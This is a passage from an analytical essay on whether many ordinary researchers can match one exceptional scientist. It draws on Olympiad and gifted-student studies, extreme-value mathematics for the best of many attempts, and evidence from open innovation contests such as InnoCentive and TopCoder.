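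Tests taken before a career begins avoid this delay and predate most of the reputation and support that complicate Q. Agarwal and Gaulé (2018), whose results Daniel and Todd report, followed participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students with a maximum score of 42. Each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematical publications and 4.5% more citations later. If the percentages compound, a participant who scored ten points higher than another would have about 29% more publications and 55% more citations.

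Agarwal and Gaulé found that the link was almost as strong among people who had competed in the same year and taken their doctorates at the same university. This makes it unlikely that the link exists because a strong result helps a student get into a better university. A medal could still bring confidence or attention from professors, as the barnstars did on Wikipedia.

Daniel and Todd also describe studies of children with exceptional test scores. Among 1,586 people who scored in the top 1% in mathematics at age 13, those with higher scores were more likely to have a patent or scientific publication later, even after the researchers controlled for their highest degree. In another study, people who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal ability had achieved at least as much by age 40 as people in the top 1 in 100 had by age 50. Differences in ability therefore seem to matter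 even among people who are all far above average.

How much they matter again depends on the measure. By the same compounding, an Olympiad participant with a perfect 42 would have about 3.4 times the citations of one who scored 14. The gap may be far larger for the most important results. Agarwal and Gaulé found that an Olympiad gold medallist was about a hundred times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten best mathematics programmes. Those graduates are well above ordinary mathematicians, so on this measure more than a hundred ordinary mathematicians would be needed to match one gold medallist.

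## How fast does the best of many attempts improve?

Matching one paper by a top physicist takes 4 papers by median physicists when the target is 20 citations, and 220 when it is 1,000. Under many distributions, the ratio grows like this when a funder cares only about the best result. The best of a thousand attempts will usually be better than the best of a hundred, but how much better depends on the upper tail of the distribution of quality.

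### From one attempt to many

The quality of each attempt can be treated as a random draw from a distribution, so the best of N attempts is the highest of N draws. Let F(x) be the chance that one attempt is no better than x. The best of N is no better than x only if every attempt is no better than x. If the attempts are independent, the chance of that is F(x)ᴺ.

Suppose 1% of research proposals exceed some level of quality. The chance that none of 100 proposals exceeds it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. With 1,000 proposals, there is the same 37% chance that none exceeds a level that only 0.1% of proposals exceed. So ten times as many attempts have the same chance of reaching a level ten times as rare. The table shows how much higher that level is under five distributions. The log-normal and power-law columns use the same curves as the imaginary fields in the earlier tables.

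| Attempts | Uniform, from 0 to 100 | Normal, standard deviations above the mean | Exponential, multiple of the mean | Log-normal, multiple of the median | Power law (α = 2), multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9 | 1.54 | 2.9 | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 99.0 | 2.51 | 5.2 | 18 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 99.9 | 3.24 | 7.5 | 38 | 40 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999 | 4.86 | 14.4 | 220 | 1,250 |

In the uniform column, results have an upper limit, as when a process can't be more than 100% efficient. The best of ten attempts already comes within 10% of that limit.

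In an exponential distribution, the chance of exceeding x times the mean is e to the power −x. On average, one attempt in N therefore exceeds ln N times the mean, where ln N is the natural logarithm of N. Every tenfold increase in attempts raises this threshold by the same amount, about 2.3 times the mean.

The tail of a normal curve falls faster, roughly as e to the power −x²/2, where x is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. Setting this equal to 1/N puts the best of N attempts about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. This formula is slightly too high. For a million attempts it gives 5.26, and the correct figure is 4.86. The first hundred attempts raise the best result to 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the next 999,900 add about 2.4 more.

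For log-normal quality, the logarithm of the best attempt grows as in the normal column, so the best attempt grows roughly as e to the power s√(2 ln N), where s is the standard deviation of the logarithm. This eventually grows faster than any power of ln N but slower than any positive power of N. Under a power law, one attempt in N exceeds a level proportional to N to the power 1/α. If α is 2, a hundred times as many attempts give a best result ten times as good, whatever the starting number. *Extremes and Recurrence in Dynamical Systems* (2016) derives the exponential and power-law results in this way.

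After a thousand attempts, the log-normal and power-law columns are almost equal, at 38 and 40, but after a million they differ almost sixfold. A funder with records of a thousand past attempts may therefore have no good way to predict how good the best of a million would be.

### Three families of extremes

As N grows, the distribution of the best of N attempts, with its scale adjusted for N, usually approaches one of three shapes. The distribution of single attempts determines which one, as Hansen (2020) reviews in *The Three Extreme Value Distribution*. Distributions with a ceiling like the uniform distribution's lead to the Weibull family, and power laws lead to the Fréchet family. Normal, exponential and log-normal distributions lead to the Gumbel family, although the best of N grows at very different speeds for each. *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) gives the exact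 adjustments for several common distributions.

Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) show in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* that if single ideas follow a curve from one of these three families, the best of N ideas follows a curve from the same family. Its location, a point near the peak, is higher by σ(N^ξ − 1)/ξ, where σ measures the spread of the curve for single ideas and ξ describes its tail. The value of ξ is 1/α for a power law, zero for the Gumbel family and negative for distributions with a ceiling. If σ is 1, a hundred ideas raise the location by 18 when ξ is 0.5, by 4.6 when ξ is zero and by 1.8 when ξ is −0.5. In the last case, no number of ideas can raise it by more than 2.

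The families also differ in how predictable the best attempt is. Four times out of five, the best of 1,000 attempts lies between 2.8 and 3.7 standard deviations above the mean if quality is normally distributed, and between 15 and 69 times the median if it follows a power law with α = 2. Under that power law, the upper limit is still almost five times the lower one even with a million attempts, so two equally good groups of any size can easily have very different best results.

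### When is another attempt worth its price?

Dahan and Mendelson (2001), in *An Extreme-Value Model of Concept Testing*, applied this mathematics to companies that test several product designs and develop the most profitable one. Each further test raises the expected profit of the best design but costs money. They solved the problem for profits that follow extreme-value distributions. They found that how the number of tests and total spending change when tests become cheaper depends on the tail of the distribution and on how the spread of profits compares with the cost of a test.

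Suppose a company pays $1,000 for each test, and profits follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $100,000. The Nth test raises the expected best profit by $100,000/N, so the company should stop after about 100 tests. If the price of a test falls to $500, it should run about 200 tests, which keeps its total spending at about $100,000.

If profits follow a power law with α = 2, halving the price of a test quadruples the optimal number of tests and doubles total spending. If profits are uniform between zero and some maximum, the number of tests rises by only about 41% and spending falls by 29%. In research, likewise, cheaper attempts justify a larger total budget only if the distribution of results has a heavy enough tail. Cheaper attempts alone don't justify replacing one careful project with a thousand quick ones.

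### Matching a hundred exceptional attempts

Now suppose that the quality of everyone's attempts follows a normal curve with the same standard deviation, but an exceptional researcher's mean is d standard deviations higher than an ordinary researcher's. If she makes 100 attempts, her expected best is d + 2.51 standard deviations above the ordinary mean, or 3.51 when d is 1. Ordinary researchers would need about 2,600 attempts in total to match that, 26 times as many as she makes.

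The ratio is this high because only about one in 4,400 ordinary attempts exceeds 3.51, compared with one in 165 of the exceptional scientist's. If d is 3, the ordinary researchers would need about 32 million attempts. If each of them also makes 100 attempts, the ratio of people is the same as the ratio of attempts.

| Exceptional researcher's advantage (d) | Ratio if she makes one attempt | Ratio if she makes 100 attempts | Ratio for the equivalent advantage under a power law (α = 2) |
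|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 26 | 9 |
| 2 | 27 | 1,800 | 81 |
| 3 | 440 | 320,000 | 730 |

The more attempts she makes, the harder she is to replace, even if the ordinary researchers increase their attempts in proportion. Her best of 100 attempts lies much further into the tail of the normal curve than her average attempt, and the curve falls more steeply there. If she makes 10,000 attempts instead, the ratio for d = 1 rises to 94.

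The last column treats the advantage as a multiple. In the log-normal field of the earlier tables, one standard deviation triples quality, so advantages of 1, 2 and 3 standard deviations mean attempts that are 3, 9 and 27 times as good. The middle columns hold for the logarithm of quality. Under a power law, making an attempt k times as good multiplies its chance of exceeding a high level x by k to the power α, because it has the same effect as lowering that level to x/k. Someone whose attempts are three times as good is therefore worth nine ordinary researchers when α is 2, whether everyone makes one attempt or a thousand.

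A heavier tail in the quality of attempts makes exceptional people easier to replace, because an ordinary researcher then sometimes produces something extraordinary by luck. A heavier tail in people's abilities has the opposite effect, because it increases k.

Sinatra and colleagues' model of physicists, in which a paper's impact is Q times luck, gives a rough estimate of how many median careers it takes to match an exceptional physicist's best paper. On a logarithmic scale, a top-1% physicist's Q is 1.1 standard deviations of luck above the median. Over a typical career of 28 papers, that physicist's most cited paper should be 3.1 of these standard deviations above a median physicist's average paper. Median physicists would need about 660 papers, or about 23 careers, to match it. Matching the best paper of a physicist in the top 1 in 10,000 would take about 270 careers.

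These figures depend heavily on how much of the variation is luck. If luck's share were 55% instead of 82%, as in some other fields Janosov and colleagues studied, it would take about 1,100 median careers to match one in the top 1%. Q's larger role would raise the top physicist's average, and luck's smaller role would make it harder for the others to catch up by chance. If luck in physics followed a power law with α = 2 instead of a log-normal distribution, about eight careers would be enough.

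### Attempts that resemble one another

The formula F(x)ᴺ holds only for independent attempts. Ordinary researchers who went to similar universities and read the same papers are likely to try similar things, which makes their attempts correlated. If a conjecture can't be proved with the standard techniques, a thousand mathematicians using those techniques will all fail.

Suppose every pair of attempts has the same correlation, ρ. Each attempt's quality is then the sum of a part that all attempts share, with variance ρ, and an individual part, with variance 1 − ρ. Choosing the best attempt doesn't change the shared part. The individual part has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ), so the gain from taking the best of N normal draws is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the draws were independent.

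If the correlation between attempts (ρ) is 0.5, the expected best of 1,000 attempts is 2.29 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.24 if the attempts are independent. This is as good as the expected best of 56 independent attempts. If ρ is 0.9, the expected best of 1,000 attempts is about as good as that of four independent ones.

Correlation between attempts also raises the substitution ratio. If the exceptional researcher's attempts are as strongly correlated with one another as the ordinary researchers' are, an advantage of d has the same effect as an advantage of d/√(1 − ρ) would have if attempts were independent. For d = 1, 100 attempts and ρ = 0.5, the ratio rises from 26 to about 130. If only the ordinary researchers' attempts are correlated, it rises to about 16,000.

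In the extreme case, two people have the same idea, but Dahan and Mendelson assumed that every design was different. In *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, Kornish and Ulrich (2011) examined five sets of ideas, 1,368 in total, to find out how often this happens. The ideas came from students of innovation and product development, about half of them mid-career professionals, who had worked separately and typically suggested five ideas each. Four sets concerned new businesses or products, and the fifth concerned technology for university classrooms. Kornish and Ulrich gave 230 raters lists of about 80 ideas and asked them to group the similar ones and the essentially identical ones. They counted two ideas as the same if at least 70% of the raters who saw both had called them identical.

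Repeats were rare. The number of different ideas was 93% to 96% of the total in the four broader sets and 87% in the classroom set. With a threshold of 50% of raters, the classroom figure fell to 69%.

Kornish and Ulrich then used a method from wildlife ecology to estimate how many ideas remained to be found. Someone who catches fish, releases them and keeps catching the same ones can infer that the lake holds few fish. If a pool holds T equally likely ideas, N suggestions should contain about T(1 − e^(−N/T)) different ideas. They estimated T at between 2,000 and 2,800 for the four broader sets and about 1,100 for classroom technology. Allowing some ideas to be more likely than others raised the estimates slightly.

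By this formula, 1,000 suggestions for the classroom would contain about 660 different ideas, and 10,000 would contain practically all 1,100. If the quality of different ideas followed a normal curve and didn't depend on how common they were, the best of 1,000 suggestions would average 3.12 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.24 if none repeated, so repetition would make little difference at this point. But the best of 10,000 would average only 3.27 instead of 3.85, and the best of a million would be no better.

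The size of the pool of ideas depends on who is suggesting them. Kornish and Ulrich point out that schoolchildren, engineers and surgeons would think of different surgical instruments. An exceptional researcher who draws on a wider pool than other people can therefore have an infinite substitution ratio, even if her average idea is no better than theirs.

On the other hand, unusual ideas weren't generally better in these data. Ideas from larger clusters of similar ideas received significantly higher ratings in five of ten tests, and ideas from smaller clusters did so in none. The relationship was weak, and it may exist because many students share the same everyday problems, such as tangled cables. An obvious approach to an old mathematical problem is less promising, because many people have probably tried it already.

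### Choosing without knowing which is best

The gain from many attempts also shrinks if nobody can tell which one is best. Selection accuracy, r, is the correlation between the judged quality of attempts and their true quality. If both follow normal curves, an attempt judged to be z standard deviations above the mean has a true quality that is, on average, r × z standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the attempt with the highest judged quality therefore gives, on average, r times the gain from choosing the one that is truly best.

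With r at 0.5, choosing from 1,000 attempts gains 1.62 standard deviations, as much as choosing from 12 with perfect judgement. Imperfect judgement also makes an exceptional researcher harder to replace. Her higher average helps her even if judges choose badly among her attempts, whereas ordinary researchers depend on the judges to find their rare successes. If the judges are equally accurate for both, her advantage d has the same effect as an advantage of d/r under perfect judgement. With r at 0.5 and d at 1, matching the best of her 100 attempts takes ordinary researchers 1,800 times as many attempts, up from 26 times with perfect judgement.

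Girotra and colleagues measured both the quality of ideas and people's ability to choose among them. They recruited 44 students from a product design course and put them in groups of four. In one task, a group worked together for 30 minutes. In the other, its members worked alone for 10 minutes and then together for 20. Every student tried both methods, each time proposing either new sports products or new products for student rooms. At the end, each group chose its five best ideas.

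The students produced 443 ideas. A panel of 41 business students rated their commercial value from 1 to 10, with at least 20 ratings per idea. Another 88 students rated how likely they would be to buy each product.

| | Worked alone first | Together throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group | 28.5 | 11.8 |
| Average commercial value of all ideas | 4.79 | 4.52 |
| Average of the five best ideas | 6.03 | 5.18 |
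| Average of the five ideas the group chose | 4.63 | 4.77 |

Groups whose members began alone had 2.4 times as many ideas as groups that worked together from the start, and their five best ideas were clearly better. The gap between the five best was about three times the gap between the averages. Much of this difference comes from the number of ideas, because five ideas are about the best sixth of 28 but more than two fifths of 12. It is still a real advantage for working alone first, since both methods used the same people for the same amount of time.

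The groups that began alone lost this advantage when they chose among their ideas. The five ideas they chose had slightly lower commercial value than their average idea, while groups that worked together throughout chose ideas slightly better than their own average. The difference between the two methods' chosen ideas wasn't statistically significant. Students were slightly more willing to buy the ideas chosen by groups that began alone, at 4.95 compared with 4.63. The rank correlation between the groups' own rankings and the panel's ratings of commercial value was 0.16 after working alone first and 0.08 after working together throughout. People's rankings of their own ideas, made while still alone, were more accurate than either kind of group's rankings.

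If r is 0.16, choosing from a thousand attempts gains about half a standard deviation, slightly less than choosing the better of two with perfect judgement. Choosing from a million gains about 0.78 standard deviations, roughly the same as choosing from ten when r is 0.5. A funder whose judges are this inaccurate would gain much more by improving their judgement than by paying for more proposals.

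Scientists evaluating a colleague's experiment may judge better than students ranking their own ideas after half an hour. For a finished proof, r may be close to 1, since other mathematicians can check it. But a funder who can't afford every approach to the conjecture has to choose among them before anyone knows which will work, when r is probably much lower.

Girotra and colleagues also tested the claim that groups produce better ideas because members build on one another's suggestions. Judges scored how closely each idea resembled the one before it. Groups that worked together throughout built on earlier ideas more often, but this didn't produce more ideas or better ones. But the students had little time and only short descriptions to work with, so nobody could test an idea and use the result to design the next.

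Some people produced much better ideas than others. Girotra and colleagues suggest that if such differences persist, an organisation might identify the best performers and then use only them. Neither they nor Kornish and Ulrich can determine how much such people are worth, because a 10-point rating can't show that one idea is a hundred times as valuable as another.

### Attempts that build on one another

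Everything so far assumes that nobody learns from an earlier attempt. *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* examines the trade-off in product design: testing designs at the same time is faster, but it takes more tests because designers can't use one result to plan the next test. Suppose a chemist is looking for the right temperature among 1,000 settings, and each test shows whether the setting was too hot or too cold. She can halve the remaining range with each test, so she needs at most ten. A thousand chemists working at once can finish in the time of one test, but they need up to a thousand tests.

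Repeated attempts produce larger gains when each success becomes the starting point for the next attempt. Suppose a researcher tries 100 changes to a method, each with a normally distributed effect with a mean of zero, and keeps only those that help. Each attempt improves the method by 0.4 standard deviations on average, for an expected total of 40. If she instead tried 100 separate changes to the original method, the best would improve it by 2.5 standard deviations on average.

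An exceptional researcher whose changes are one standard deviation better on average gains about 1.08 standard deviations per attempt. Five ordinary researchers who each try a change, compare results and all continue from the best version gain about 1.17 per round, slightly more than she does. Matching her best of 100 separate attempts would take 26 ordinary researchers. Five are enough here because they only have to match one of her attempts in each round, rather than a rare success from a long series.

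The example assumes that improvements stay equally easy to find and that the group can immediately tell which version is best. If comparing versions takes the group as long as making them, it completes half as many rounds and needs about 40 people to keep up with her.

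## When do open contests solve what specialists could not?

Taking the best of many attempts works well when the attempts differ and people can tell which one is best. An open contest is meant to meet both conditions. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a reliable way to find a ship's longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, who advised the board that judged the entries, insisted that only astronomy could solve the problem. The practical solution was an accurate clock built by John Harrison, an unknown carpenter and clockmaker.

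*Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) uses Harrison's story to introduce broadcast search, which means publishing a problem openly and paying for the best solution, whoever sends it. Such stories are a biased sample because people remember the contests that produced a surprise. A fairer test needs the records of every contest an organiser ran, including the failures.

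### How broadcast search works

Jeppesen and Lakhani had such records from InnoCentive, a company that grew out of the drug maker Eli Lilly in 2001. Firms used it to publish research problems, most of which their own scientists had already tried to solve, in some cases for years. A contest had five steps:

1. The firm's scientists and InnoCentive's staff wrote two or three pages describing the problem and the criteria that a solution had to meet.
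2. They worded the description so that scientists from many fields could understand it.
3. The firm set a deadline and a prize, which averaged about $30,000. For 58% of problems it asked for a working demonstration, and for the rest a written solution was enough.
4. Anyone could register and read a summary, then see the full description after agreeing to the terms. Entrants didn't know who else was working on the problem.
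5. The firm judged the entries without knowing who had sent them, and could pay for one, several or none. Winners handed over the rights to their solutions.

A presentation published by the National Academies describes a firm's contest to find a way to make a certain chemical in at most two steps, with a yield above 80%, a purity above 95% and a cost below $100 a kilogram. Entrants had to send in two grams of the chemical. Of the 221 people who expressed interest, ten sent samples, and a retired scientist with a laboratory in his backyard won.

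### Who solved InnoCentive's problems?

Jeppesen and Lakhani examined 166 problems that InnoCentive sent, on behalf of 26 firms, to as many as 80,000 registered scientists. About 14,700 people downloaded at least one full description, and 993 submitted a solution. The firms declared 49 problems solved, or 29.5%, and paid for 75 entries from 59 people.

This is a good result for problems that the firms' own scientists had mostly failed to solve. However, the firms chose which problems to publish and may have picked ones they expected outsiders could solve. Solved problems received an average of 17 entries, compared with seven for unsolved ones. More attempts may have made success more likely, but easier problems probably also attracted more entrants.

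To find out who won, Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed everyone who had submitted a solution and received 320 complete answers, including 39 from winners. Respondents rated how far the problem was from their own expertise, from 1 (inside their field) through 4 (at its boundary) to 7 (outside it). People who gave higher ratings were more likely to have won, with each extra point adding an estimated 3.3% to the odds.

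The typical winner was still inside their own field, though closer to its edge than the typical loser. The correlation that Jeppesen and Lakhani report between distance and winning implies that winners rated their distance at about 3.3 on average, compared with 2.8 for other entrants. Both averages are below 4, which puts them inside the field.

Jeppesen and Lakhani also tested whether people outside the scientific establishment did better. They used being a woman as a stand-in for being an outsider, because earlier research had found that women were often excluded from the inner circles of science. They estimated that being a woman raised an entrant's probability of winning by 23.4%.

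The difference is much smaller in the simple counts. Nine of the 113 women who entered won (8.0%), compared with 50 of the 880 men (5.7%). If women and men had been equally likely to win, about seven women would have been expected to win, so the difference could easily be chance. The larger estimate comes from the survey sample, which included seven winning women, and from a statistical correction for who chose to enter.

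That correction uses data on 12,786 people who had downloaded a problem, most of whom never entered. It works best if some of the factors that affect whether people enter have no effect on whether they would win. Two of the factors Jeppesen and Lakhani used were the size of the prize and whether the firm wanted a working demonstration. But they suggest that both may reflect how hard a problem is, which would also affect the chance of winning. The result for distance is fragile too. It was no longer statistically significant when they left out the 36 people who had worked in teams, which they attribute to the smaller sample.

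Even if both results are correct, they apply only to people who chose to enter. A physicist with nothing to offer on a chemistry problem doesn't send a solution, so the physicists who enter are mostly those who noticed something useful. Jeppesen and Lakhani describe a firm that couldn't explain an abnormality in a toxicology study, even after consulting outside specialists. A protein crystallographer solved the problem with methods common in her field. But a firm that hired protein crystallographers at random to work on toxicology would probably do badly. Women may likewise have entered only when they were confident of winning, in which case their success would reflect caution about entering rather than a different way of thinking.

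The firms' own attempts also changed which problems reached the contests. If a field's usual methods can solve a problem, the firm's specialists will probably solve it, and the firm will never post it. Outsiders therefore compete on problems for which those methods have already failed. Specialists may do much better than outsiders on a problem that nobody has tried.

### A biology problem without the biology

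A contest on immune genes gives a more direct comparison with specialists' work. The body makes each antibody gene by joining one segment from each of three sets, and letters of the genetic code may be added, lost or changed in the process. Researchers who have read 100,000 of these genes need to work out which segments went into each. Lakhani, Boudreau, Loh and colleagues (2013), in *Prize-based contests can provide solutions to computational biology problems*, turned this into a text puzzle. Contestants received long strings of letters, each made by joining three shorter strings with some errors, and had to write a program that identified the three shorter strings.

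The organisers ran the contest for two weeks on TopCoder, a website for programming competitions, with $6,000 in prizes. They scored programs on both accuracy and speed. Contestants had one set of data to practise on and could check their scores on a second set that they couldn't see. The organisers kept a third set for the final scoring, so that a program tuned too closely to the earlier data would gain nothing.

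Of the 733 people who took part, 122 submitted a total of 654 programs. None were computational biologists, and only five worked in research and development or the life sciences. The organisers compared each person's final program with two existing ones: MegaBLAST, a general tool from the US National Institutes of Health, and idAb, which one of the organisers had written for this task.

MegaBLAST identified 72% of the segments correctly, and 30 contestants did better. idAb identified 77%, and 16 contestants did better. Eight reached 80%, which was close to the highest possible score because some genes had lost the information needed to identify their segments. The gains in speed were much larger. For a million genes, MegaBLAST took more than four hours and idAb took 47 minutes. Contest programs that were at least as accurate took 89 seconds on average, and the three fastest took 16 seconds.

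About 13% of the people who submitted programs beat idAb's accuracy, so five of them picked at random would have had an even chance of including someone who did. By this measure, about five contestants could replace the specialist. That ratio is very low, but the contestants weren't a random sample of programmers. Five out of six participants never submitted anything, and those who did were probably more capable or more confident.

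The contest also did not compare the programmers with the best that biologists could do. MegaBLAST was designed for general use and idAb was the work of a single team, and either might have been faster if its makers had been competing for a prize. Much of the skill the task required was in programming rather than biology, and the contest gave the biologists access to good programmers. Three computer scientists who reviewed the entries found ten basic techniques, including ways of making a processor handle up to 16 characters at once. MegaBLAST used four of the ten and idAb used three.

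*Advancing Computational Biology and Bioinformatics Research Through Open Innovation Competitions* (2019) describes three later contests that also produced large improvements over established methods. One was again about antibodies, and the other two were about gene activity. Because these are selected examples, a laboratory can't use them to estimate how often such a contest would fail.

### When do more rivals help?

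When entrants work independently, adding more of them to a contest cannot lower the expected best result if everyone tries as hard as before. But a person with many rivals has less chance of winning and may not try as hard. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, measured both effects in a different kind of TopCoder contest, where programmers had 75 minutes to solve three problems.

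TopCoder divided the programmers, usually several hundred, into virtual rooms of up to 20 and ranked each person within their room. Some people registered but didn't turn up, so rooms working on the same problem had different numbers of contestants, usually between 15 and 20. Boudreau and colleagues compared 9,661 cases of a room working on a problem, and adjusted for the contestants' skill ratings from earlier contests.

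They also separated problems in one area of programming from those that combined several. Problems in one area usually had a standard approach. One asked how many overlapping playing cards it takes to form a bridge of a given length over the edge of a table, and 82% of the submitted solutions were correct. Another problem, about tactics in a basketball game, combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Only 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it, and one contestant wrote afterwards that almost everybody had solved it differently.

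| Change for each added rival, in points | Average score in the room | Best score in the room |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | −4.6 | −0.9 |
| Problems in one area | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Problems combining several areas | −2.3 | +2.2 |

Each added rival lowered the average score, which was about 283 points, by 1.6%. The best score hardly changed overall, and its drop of 0.9 points could be chance. On problems in one area, though, the best score fell as the number of rivals grew, because extra attempts add little if everyone uses the same method. On problems that combined several areas, the chance that somebody would find a good approach outweighed the loss of effort from facing more rivals. Boudreau and colleagues inferred this loss from the scores, since everyone had the same 75 minutes and nobody could observe how hard they were thinking.

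By their estimates, raising the average skill rating in a room by 100 points, about a quarter of the standard deviation among contestants, raised the best score by about 11 points. On problems that combined several areas, adding five contestants produced the same gain. On problems in one area, adding contestants lowered the best score.

These results can't show what happens when an organiser admits thousands of people. If attempts are independent and their quality is normally distributed, going from 15 to 20 people raises the expected best result by only 0.13 standard deviations, so large gains were impossible within this range. Each added rival may also reduce effort less in a larger contest, since someone with 5,000 rivals may hardly notice another 500.

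### Contests in which people build on one another's work

Only about one in ten of InnoCentive's entrants belonged to a team, and Jeppesen and Lakhani found that most entrants hadn't consulted anyone else. Other contests have succeeded because people combined their work.

In 2006 the film rental company Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could improve the accuracy of its film recommendations by 10%. Boudreau and colleagues report that 5,169 individuals and teams submitted entries. Three competing teams merged to form the team that won in 2009, which blended the predictions of many different models. A model that was worse than the leader's could still improve the blend if it made different mistakes. The teams' contributions therefore partly added up, so judging the crowd by its best single attempt would understate what it contributed.

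The Vesuvius Challenge, which began in 2023, also benefited from contestants combining their work. Its organisers published X-ray scans of papyrus scrolls burnt in the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79, and offered prizes for reading the text inside. They paid smaller prizes along the way and encouraged winners to publish their methods so that others could build on them. The $700,000 grand prize went to three young researchers, Youssef Nader, Luke Farritor and Julian Schilliger, who had each won smaller prizes before they formed a team. The contest also drew on methods for digitally unrolling damaged scrolls, which the computer scientist Brent Seales and his colleagues had spent many years developing.

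Foldit, a computer game in which players solve puzzles about the shapes of proteins, goes further in adapting a problem to people without specialist training. Lakhani and colleagues note that players with no background in biochemistry have solved problems that expert research programmes had failed to solve. Players can also build procedures for folding proteins, and the best of these matched procedures that academics had developed. But experts first had to turn the chemistry into pictures and build the game, an approach that works only for spatial problems of this kind. The text puzzle about antibody genes needed no special software, because TopCoder already had a website and thousands of programmers.

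Even rivals in a contest may borrow from one another, so their attempts aren't always independent. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) defines an AI competition as one in which independent teams make parallel attempts at a problem with an objective score. But Tausczik and Wang studied 25 contests on Kaggle, a data science competition website, and found that 10% of users shared code while a contest was still running. Those with middling results were the most likely to share. Shared code can help weak entrants improve quickly, but it also makes their attempts more correlated.

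### Do the same people keep winning?

Prizes at InnoCentive were widely spread, which suggests that the crowd was not mainly a way to find a few people who could win most contests. According to Jeppesen and Lakhani, 87.5% of winners had one winning entry and 8% had two. Two contract research laboratories had three and four wins, but different staff members were responsible each time. Data science contests also seem to have many new winners. KDnuggets' *What makes a winning entry in a Machine Learning competition?* (2021) reports that over 80% of the winners in its data had never won before.

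Neither figure shows that past winners have no advantage. InnoCentive's entrants averaged only about 1.7 solutions, and fewer than 5% of solutions won. If every entry had been equally likely to win, about one in 500 people who entered twice would have won both times. Most winners would therefore have only one win even if they were several times as able as the other entrants.

KDnuggets concludes that newcomers as a group have a much better chance of winning, but newcomers usually far outnumber past winners. Suppose 99% of entrants are newcomers and they take 80% of the prizes. Past winners, the other 1%, take the remaining 20%, so each past winner is about 25 times as likely to win as each newcomer. Testing whether ability lasts therefore requires the number of entrants in each group as well as the number of winners.

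The software contests are better evidence because the same people competed repeatedly. In Boudreau and colleagues' data, the correlation between a contestant's rating from earlier contests and their score on a new problem was 0.58, so ratings could account for about a third of the variation in scores. All the contestants were in TopCoder's upper division, and including weaker programmers might well show a stronger link. Lasting differences in skill therefore matter a great deal in at least some contests.

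InnoCentive's problems came from dozens of scientific disciplines, so the person best suited to one problem was probably seldom the best suited to the next. There may be nobody, for example, who is exceptional at both polymers and toxicology. TopCoder's short programming problems drew on a much smaller range of skills, so the same programmer can be exceptional week after week. For a firm with a hundred unrelated problems, a large and varied group of scientists may be more useful than any single scientist.

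### Finding the right person or doing without them

Some open contests succeed mainly because somebody in the crowd already knows most of the answer, so their results may not show that many ordinary researchers can do the work of an exceptional one. Among InnoCentive's winners, 72.5% based their entry at least partly on solutions that they or others had already developed. Winners reported spending 112 hours on their entry, or less than three weeks of full-time work, on problems that had occupied some firms for years. Many entrants were also highly trained, as 65% of those who answered the survey had doctorates.

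Suppose one scientist in 20,000 knows a technique that would solve a firm's problem. If the firm hires 1,000 scientists at random, it has about a 5% chance of hiring someone who knows the technique. If it publishes the problem to 80,000 scientists, there is a 98% chance that at least one of them knows it, and the firm pays only the winner. This would not show that 80,000 ordinary scientists had together matched one exceptional scientist, because nearly all of them would have done no work on the problem. At InnoCentive, about 240 people read the full description of a typical problem, and only ten sent a solution.

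Publishing a problem helps much less if the solution requires years of work by an unusually able person. The contest can succeed only if that person notices the problem and is willing to work on it without a guarantee of payment. A good test is whether the contest would have succeeded without its winner. In the antibody contest, 29 other people would still have beaten MegaBLAST's accuracy, so no single contestant was necessary. At InnoCentive, 71% of the solved problems had a single winning entry. Many of these problems might have remained unsolved without the winner, although some of the other entries may also have met the criteria.

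The same test applies to the foundation's conjecture. If the foundation offers a prize for a proof and 40 mathematicians send correct ones, ordinary mathematicians can evidently do this work. If only one does and the next best attempt is far from complete, the contest was a cheap way to find either an exceptional mathematician or an ordinary one who happened to know the right technique. The winner's later work would help the foundation tell which.

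### What a contest costs

A failed contest costs little for a firm that pays only for solutions, but the entrants still lose the time they spent. Multiplying the average hours in Jeppesen and Lakhani's survey by the number of entries gives about 61,000 hours for the 166 problems, or about 1,240 hours for each one solved. Losing entrants did 86% of this work and were not paid for it. The estimate is rough, because the problems in the survey were easier than average, and it omits people who worked on a problem but gave up. A firm that had to pay for every hour might find a contest more expensive than hiring a specialist for six months.

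The antibody contest paid $6,000 in prizes for 2,684 hours of work, or about $2.24 an hour, not counting the time the organisers spent preparing. Lakhani and colleagues warn that organisers must prepare test data very carefully, because contestants will find any accidental pattern that raises their score and probably exploit it. A program could then win without being useful to a biologist.

Contestants may accept these odds because they enjoy the work, want a reputation or hope for a job. Boudreau and colleagues found that added rivals also reduced effort in contests without cash prizes, and TopCoder's managers saw little difference in performance whether or not they offered money. But few people could spend five years on a problem with so little chance of being paid. A contest that needs years of work from each entrant would attract far fewer attempts, unless the organiser paid for progress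 along the way.

### Problems that nobody can post

Jeppesen and Lakhani call a clear statement of the problem and criteria for a solution indispensable to broadcast search. Large research problems rarely come in this form, and somebody has to divide them into parts that other people can solve separately. The biologists who ran the antibody contest, rather than the contestants, had to notice that matching gene segments was holding up their research, see that it was a problem about text, and choose a score that rewarded useful programs.

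The foundation could post its conjecture, but it couldn't easily post a request for the most important unsolved question in mathematics, because judges would disagree about the answer for decades. Thinking of a good problem was the first of Shockley's eight hurdles, and most contests clear it for the entrants. Contests therefore provide little evidence about how many ordinary researchers it would take to match a scientist whose main strength is choosing problems.

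Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest that when nobody solves a published problem, the firm may have divided it badly, so that its parts depend on one another in ways entrants can't see from the description. In that case, more entrants wouldn't help until someone who understood the whole project divided it differently.

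## Can a varied group outperform the ablest individuals?

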